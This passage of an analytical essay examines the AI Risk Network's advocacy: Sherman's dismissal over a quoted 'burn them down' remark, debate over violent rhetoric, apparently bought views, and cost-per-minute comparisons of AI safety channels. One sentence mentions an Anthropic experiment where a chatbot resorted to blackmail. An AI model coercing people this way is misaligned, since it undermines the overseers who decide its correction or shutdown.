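Competition is another obstacle. After Coxon resigned, WNMU-FM (2026) reported that worried researchers want governments to make the companies slow down, perhaps through something like an arms control treaty between the United States and China. They reason that no company or country will slow down unless the others do. Pressure on American companies alone would leave Chinese ones free to continue. Sherman's approach could help build support for a treaty, but it can't replace one.

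He is less definite about the final goal. When he joined CAIS in 2025, he said that building such machines "needs to stop". According to the AI Risk Network's notes, he has since compared what he wants to the caution flag in motor racing, speaking on *Warning Shots*. The flag makes every driver slow down until the track is clear and someone decides the race can restart.

Sherman's requests of ordinary people have become more practical. In the Center for AI Safety's 2025 announcement, he said that anyone who can talk about AI risk at home is "already part of the solution". By August 2026 his show was telling listeners to ask their local fire marshal whether the batteries at a proposed data centre had passed a particular safety test. Far more people can do this than can influence a treaty, though battery safety is only distantly related to the danger that Sherman started with.

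### The remark that ended his job at CAIS

CAIS dismissed Sherman a little over two weeks after hiring him, probably in the second half of May 2025. Transformer reported that clips from his podcast had surfaced in which he said the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to go to the companies' labs and "burn them down". The date of the remark is uncertain, but he probably made it before CAIS hired him, since the clips circulated as a compilation from his show.

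CAIS said that the "connotation of statements like this" did not reflect its values. Sherman said he regretted the language. He explained that he had meant that once people learn companies are risking the public's lives for AI, "the reasonable reaction is to shut it down".

In the online argument that followed, his defenders said he was predicting how people would react if they understood the danger, and that critics had taken the line from many hours of talk. They accused CAIS of giving in to a pressure campaign. One pointed out that American law treats speech as incitement only when it calls for violence in the near future, and said Sherman had made no such call.

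His critics were less concerned with the law. They argued that a public speaker's audience includes people who are unwell or easily led, and that some of them may hear encouragement the speaker did not intend. Others thought someone could reasonably say such things, but perhaps not as the spokesperson of an organisation that needs allies in government.

Sherman's words don't fit well with the defence that he was only making a prediction, because "proper" is a judgement about what people ought to do, and so is "reasonable" in his own clarification. He was talking about how the public might react to a danger it didn't yet understand, which is different from telling his listeners to react that way. But CAIS had hired him to speak for it on national television and could hardly have kept him on after that sentence became public.

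In November 2025, a co-founder of the protest group Stop AI disappeared after allegedly assaulting a colleague and renouncing nonviolence. Sherman had interviewed him in 2024 and made a documentary with the group. Sherman publicly begged him not to do anything violent and said that violence "would fail miserably". He also deleted both the interview and the film, according to Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*, by the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt.

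Weiss-Blatt brought up the film again in April 2026, after someone threw a petrol bomb at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. In the film, Sherman interviews Holly Elmore of PauseAI US. Weiss-Blatt said in *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) that Elmore never advocates violence in the film, but that apocalyptic talk can still radicalise anxious young followers. Goldman reported no link between Sherman and the suspect. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against confusing people who want a pause or regulation with people who want to destroy technology by force. He also said ignoring such groups' concerns can breed resentment.

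There isn't much evidence about which effect is stronger. Weiss-Blatt relies on a few alarming cases, while Transformer's article notes that decades of dire climate warnings have not produced the violence one would expect if such messages reliably radicalised people. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's current leaders, told Goldman that nonviolent organising matters more after an attack because it gives people "something other than violence to do". If she is right, Sherman's advice to question the fire marshal is safer than warning people of extinction without giving them anything to do about it.

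## How many people does the network reach, and does it change anything?

The AI Risk Network's YouTube channel had more than 200,000 subscribers in July 2025, the latest known count. It had grown fast. In an appeal probably written a few months earlier, Dads Against AGI said the channel had more than 50,000 subscribers in one paragraph and more than 100,000 in another, presumably because Sherman updated only one of them. The Center for AI Safety put the number at over 150,000 in May 2025, 18 months after the podcast began.

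A subscriber has signed up to follow a channel but may never watch it again. A view means that a video started playing, and one person can account for many views. Watch time is better evidence of interest because it measures how long people watched. The usual unit is the viewer-minute, which is one minute of video watched by one person. A like shows that a viewer approved of a video, though most viewers never leave one.

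Sherman reported that some of his "stealth-style" short videos turned 20–30% of their viewers into subscribers, which is a very high rate. Michaël Trazzi, who makes AI safety videos as The Inside View, said his most-watched TikTok clip had 1.4 million views and brought in 11,000 followers, or less than 1%. He gave these figures in the comments on *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"* (Abramovitch and Chen, 2025), which compares AI safety channels. Sherman's rate is at least 25 times Trazzi's, though TikTok is a different platform and Sherman was describing his best videos.

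Marcus Abramovitch, who led the comparison, estimated that a view bought through YouTube advertising costs about three cents. If Sherman's 25% conversion rate is right, a subscriber would cost about 12 cents and 100,000 subscribers about $12,000, which even Dads Against AGI could have afforded. But people who subscribed after watching a life tip may not want an hour-long interview about extinction.

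This also makes growth a poor guide to the channel's importance. A LessWrong post from March 2026, *subscriber count graphs of popular youtubers on asi risk* (2026), tracks Sherman's channel and eight others, including one run by his *Warning Shots* co-host Michael Zafiris, which had 162,000 subscribers. It argues that the slope of each graph matters more than the total, since YouTube channels grow exponentially. That reasoning works for a channel that grows because viewers recommend it, but a channel can also get a steep slope by spending more on advertising, and that slope lasts only while the spending continues.

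There is little evidence of a large audio audience. In June 2026 the AI Risk Network's *For Humanity* had nine ratings on Apple's US podcast page, averaging 4.4 out of 5. In March 2026 the show had 21 subscribers and 161 plays across 119 episodes on Castbox, a smaller podcast app. Most listeners never rate a podcast, and few use Castbox, so these figures don't measure the total audience. Still, a show with a large audio following would normally have more than nine ratings after two and a half years.

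### Many views, few likes

On Manifund, a commenter called GV asked the AI Risk Network why its videos had "tons of views" but extremely few likes. GV wrote that most other channels they followed had about 20 times as many likes per view, and that "it feels like the views are bought."

Langenhoven replied for the network that engagement varies widely and that likes are optional and outside the network's control. She said the network had "recently prioritized reach", especially since the rebrand. She did not say whether it had bought views, but it had asked donors to help pay for advertising, so paid promotion is the most likely explanation. Nobody outside the network knows what share of the views came from it.

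Promotion produces this pattern because it puts a video in front of people who didn't look for it. Suppose 2,000 people choose to watch an episode and 50 like it, a rate of 2.5%. The producer then buys promotion that adds 18,000 views from people who watch briefly and move on. The episode now has 20,000 views and still 50 likes, so the rate has fallen to 0.25%. Trazzi used the same totals in his comments to show how to spot a promoted podcast, and said such a rate was 20 to 40 times too low for an unpromoted video. He was writing about a couple of podcasts in Abramovitch's comparison but didn't name them.

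Buying views is legal and common. Abramovitch said that *Cognitive Revolution*, a well-regarded AI podcast, also pays to promote its videos. Trazzi saw nothing wrong with it, and Austin Chen of Manifund, Abramovitch's co-author, thought perhaps more creators should do it. It is also an obvious method for a network that wants to reach newcomers. The problem is using the resulting view count as evidence of public interest. Sherman told donors on Every.org that the network's videos "reach millions". At three cents a view, one month's budget of $50,000 would buy almost 1.7 million views, so the claim could be accurate even if hardly anyone kept watching.

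### Minutes per dollar

Abramovitch, in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers*, tried to measure what donors get for their money. He makes grants through Manifund, and he published the work with Chen in September 2025. His formula is:

*Quality-adjusted viewer-minutes = views × video length × share watched × audience quality × fidelity × alignment*

He divides the result by the cost of the videos. When a creator sent him viewing data, he used it. Otherwise he used a script to collect the views and lengths, and assumed that people watched 33% of each video. Costs include unpaid work at a market rate, so a volunteer host's hours would count. He subtracts advertising and sponsorship income.

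The last three factors are judgements:

- Audience quality starts at 1 for a random member of the human population, and rises for people with more influence or useful skills.
- Fidelity is how well a video conveys something important, compared with an average video by Robert Miles, an early AI safety YouTuber. If someone would give up two minutes of a video for one of Miles's, it scores 0.5.
- Alignment runs from −1 to 1 and depends on how closely the message matches what the person doing the scoring wants viewers to hear.

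Abramovitch found that good channels produce about 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. Buying views produces about 8 unadjusted minutes per dollar, because a view costs three cents and lasts about 15 seconds.

For example, at its reported costs of $50,000 a month, the network would have to produce 7.5 to 15 million quality-adjusted minutes a month to meet his benchmark. If it spent the whole sum on bought views, it would get about 400,000 unadjusted minutes. Adjusting for quality wouldn't close that gap. Leaving out Miles and Trazzi, the scores discussed in the comments ran from 2 to 6 for audience and from 0.3 to 0.5 for fidelity, so each minute would count as three at most.

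Michael Dickens, a commenter on *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, re-ranked the spreadsheet's ten channels by views per dollar, and the AI Risk Network came sixth. He also published two averages that combined views with viewer-minutes, from which readers can work out the minutes alone.

| Channel | Views per dollar | Viewer-minutes per dollar (average channel = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| AI in Context | 36 | 2.5 |
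| Species | 35 | 2.4 |
| *Cognitive Revolution* | 23 | 1.7 |
| Future of Life Institute podcast | 35 | 1.2 |
| AI Risk Network | 8 | 1.0 |
| The Inside View (YouTube) | 7 | 0.4 |
| Robert Miles | 7 | 0.2 |
| Rational Animations | 5 | 0.2 |
| *Doom Debates* | 1 | 0.1 |
| Michaël Trazzi (TikTok) | 217 | 0.1 |

The network ranked fifth on minutes, about average, but the figure behind that rank is doubtful. Abramovitch's entry for Miles, 31.6 million minutes for $1 million, gives the scale for the last column. On that scale, the network got about 135 viewer-minutes and 8 views per dollar, or roughly 17 minutes per view. That is a third of a 50-minute episode, which is what the script would assume if Sherman had sent no data.

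Trazzi thought 33% much too high for podcasts; viewers watched only 12% of his most popular ones. At that rate the network would get just under 50 minutes per dollar. Promotion could inflate the estimate far more, because the script would count a 15-second paid view of an hour-long episode as 20 minutes, 80 times the actual watch time. If nearly all the network's views were of that kind, it would get about two minutes per dollar, less than Abramovitch's estimate for buying views outright, since it also has to pay its staff. The real figure is probably between 2 and 50 minutes per dollar. The network could settle the question by publishing its watch time, which YouTube gives to every channel owner.

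Errors elsewhere in the spreadsheet are another reason not to rely on the ranking. Trazzi said it understated his TikTok watch time by a factor of ten. Miles calculated that it overstated his funding and left out his most popular videos, which made his cost-effectiveness look at least twelve times too low. Chen described the exercise as a first step and thought it was good to have "some made-up numbers".

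Dickens also objected to counting every minute equally, because he suspected that a viewer's hundredth minute matters far less than the first. Abramovitch responded by asking when anyone had ever taken action because of a video under a minute long. A short clip can introduce the idea of extinction risk, but someone who changes careers or starts lobbying has usually spent many hours on the subject. *For Humanity*'s advertising serves to introduce the idea, while the show itself is made for the longer engagement that can lead to action.

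The audience score is a bad fit for Sherman's aims. Abramovitch gave Miles 12, partly because people told him that Miles's videos had led them into AI safety careers. He had asked about 50 people, most of them at social events in San Francisco. He also wrote that he would rather reach a poor computer science student at MIT than a mid-level property developer in Miami. Sherman would presumably prefer the developer, who votes, talks to neighbours and has probably never heard the argument. A donor who shares Sherman's view that public pressure will be decisive should score his audience higher, but only if the audience is really watching.

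### What else the money could buy

$50,000 a month is a lot for AI safety video. The Future of Life Institute plans to spend a combined $100,000 a month on the 30 projects it has funded through its digital media accelerator, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

AI in Context, the YouTube channel of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, spent about $126,000 on its first major video, including staff time. The AI Risk Network spends that much in two and a half months. By March 2026 the video had passed 10 million views, or nearly 80 per dollar, and the channel's second had passed 3 million. A donor couldn't count on getting the same result again. The channel's staff warned that one big success is weak evidence of how the next video will do.

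Drew Spartz's channel Species had more than 300,000 subscribers in April 2026. Spartz told The Philadelphia Inquirer that his video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot resorted to blackmail did badly until he changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder". It then got 10 million views. The new title was based on a detail in Anthropic's paper, but its success shows how strong an incentive creators seeking views have to present the most frightening version of a finding.

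ControlAI paid to reach other people's audiences. The videos on its own channel received just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026. One paid collaboration with a YouTuber got 1.6 million views, and a sponsored episode of the science programme *SciShow* got 1.8 million. Nobody can work out the cost per view without the prices, but the difference in views is so large that sponsorship would have to be extremely expensive to be the worse choice.

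This is a serious challenge to Sherman's model, because established creators already have the ordinary viewers he is trying to recruit. Janet Oganah, who took part in a fellowship for people making videos about AI, mostly discusses AI and jobs on TikTok. Her audience is about 70% women and is spread across the United States, Britain, East Africa and the African diaspora. The network has to advertise to reach such people and then persuade them to stay. But a sponsor gets one episode on the creator's terms. Hank Green of *SciShow* said that he leans towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill everyone. Sherman controls his own message and can return to it every week.

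### Does anyone think or act differently?

No known survey, count of actions or outside evaluation shows that the AI Risk Network has changed anyone's mind or influenced a policy. Other groups have shown that such effects can be measured, at least roughly.

The Existential Risk Observatory, which informs the public mainly through newspapers and magazines, surveyed people to measure how many changed their minds about whether AI is an existential risk after seeing an article or video. It reported in the comments on *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"* that an average of 22% did so and kept their new view. From this it estimated that it had persuaded 1.8 million people, but it said its audience figures may be too high. The 22% probably doesn't apply to ordinary viewing, since people taking a survey pay more attention than people waiting for an advertisement to end. But the network could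 run the same kind of survey on one of its episodes for a small part of a month's budget.

In *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* (2025), Trazzi argued that viewer-minutes are the wrong measure if the aim is to get people to act. His example was a video from the small channel Siliconversations that did little except urge its viewers to email their representatives using a tool from ControlAI. It had at most 80,000 views and led to more than 2,000 emails, or at least one for every 40 views, though some people may have sent more than one. A collaboration between ControlAI and the much larger channel Rational Animations had 1.4 million views but, Trazzi understood from both groups, produced far fewer emails. A direct request to a small audience can evidently lead to more emails than a link below a popular video.

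Sherman made such requests in August and September 2025, when the notes to two episodes of the AI Risk Network's *For Humanity* asked listeners to demand AI safety laws through a page on the website of CAIS, his former employer. Neither organisation has published how many did. The same notes offered 40% off a subscription to the news service Ground News. A lasting deal with an advertiser would suggest that the audience pays attention and buys things, but the offer is missing from later notes.

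Individual listeners have responded. Jon Billow emailed Sherman and became a guest, but he is an executive who equips data centres, so he differs from the parents and workers who have never thought about AI. The online appeals' failure is discouraging, since an audience of more than 200,000 committed people would surely have given more.

The show's political guests are not evidence of influence either. Alex Bores and Bill Foster were already working on AI when they came on, so their appearances show only that Sherman can get a lawmaker's time. Stronger evidence would be a politician who took up the issue after hearing the show or hearing from its listeners, but no such case is known. Journalists seek Sherman's opinion on how to talk to the public about AI, but the best-documented news event of his campaign remains his dismissal from CAIS.
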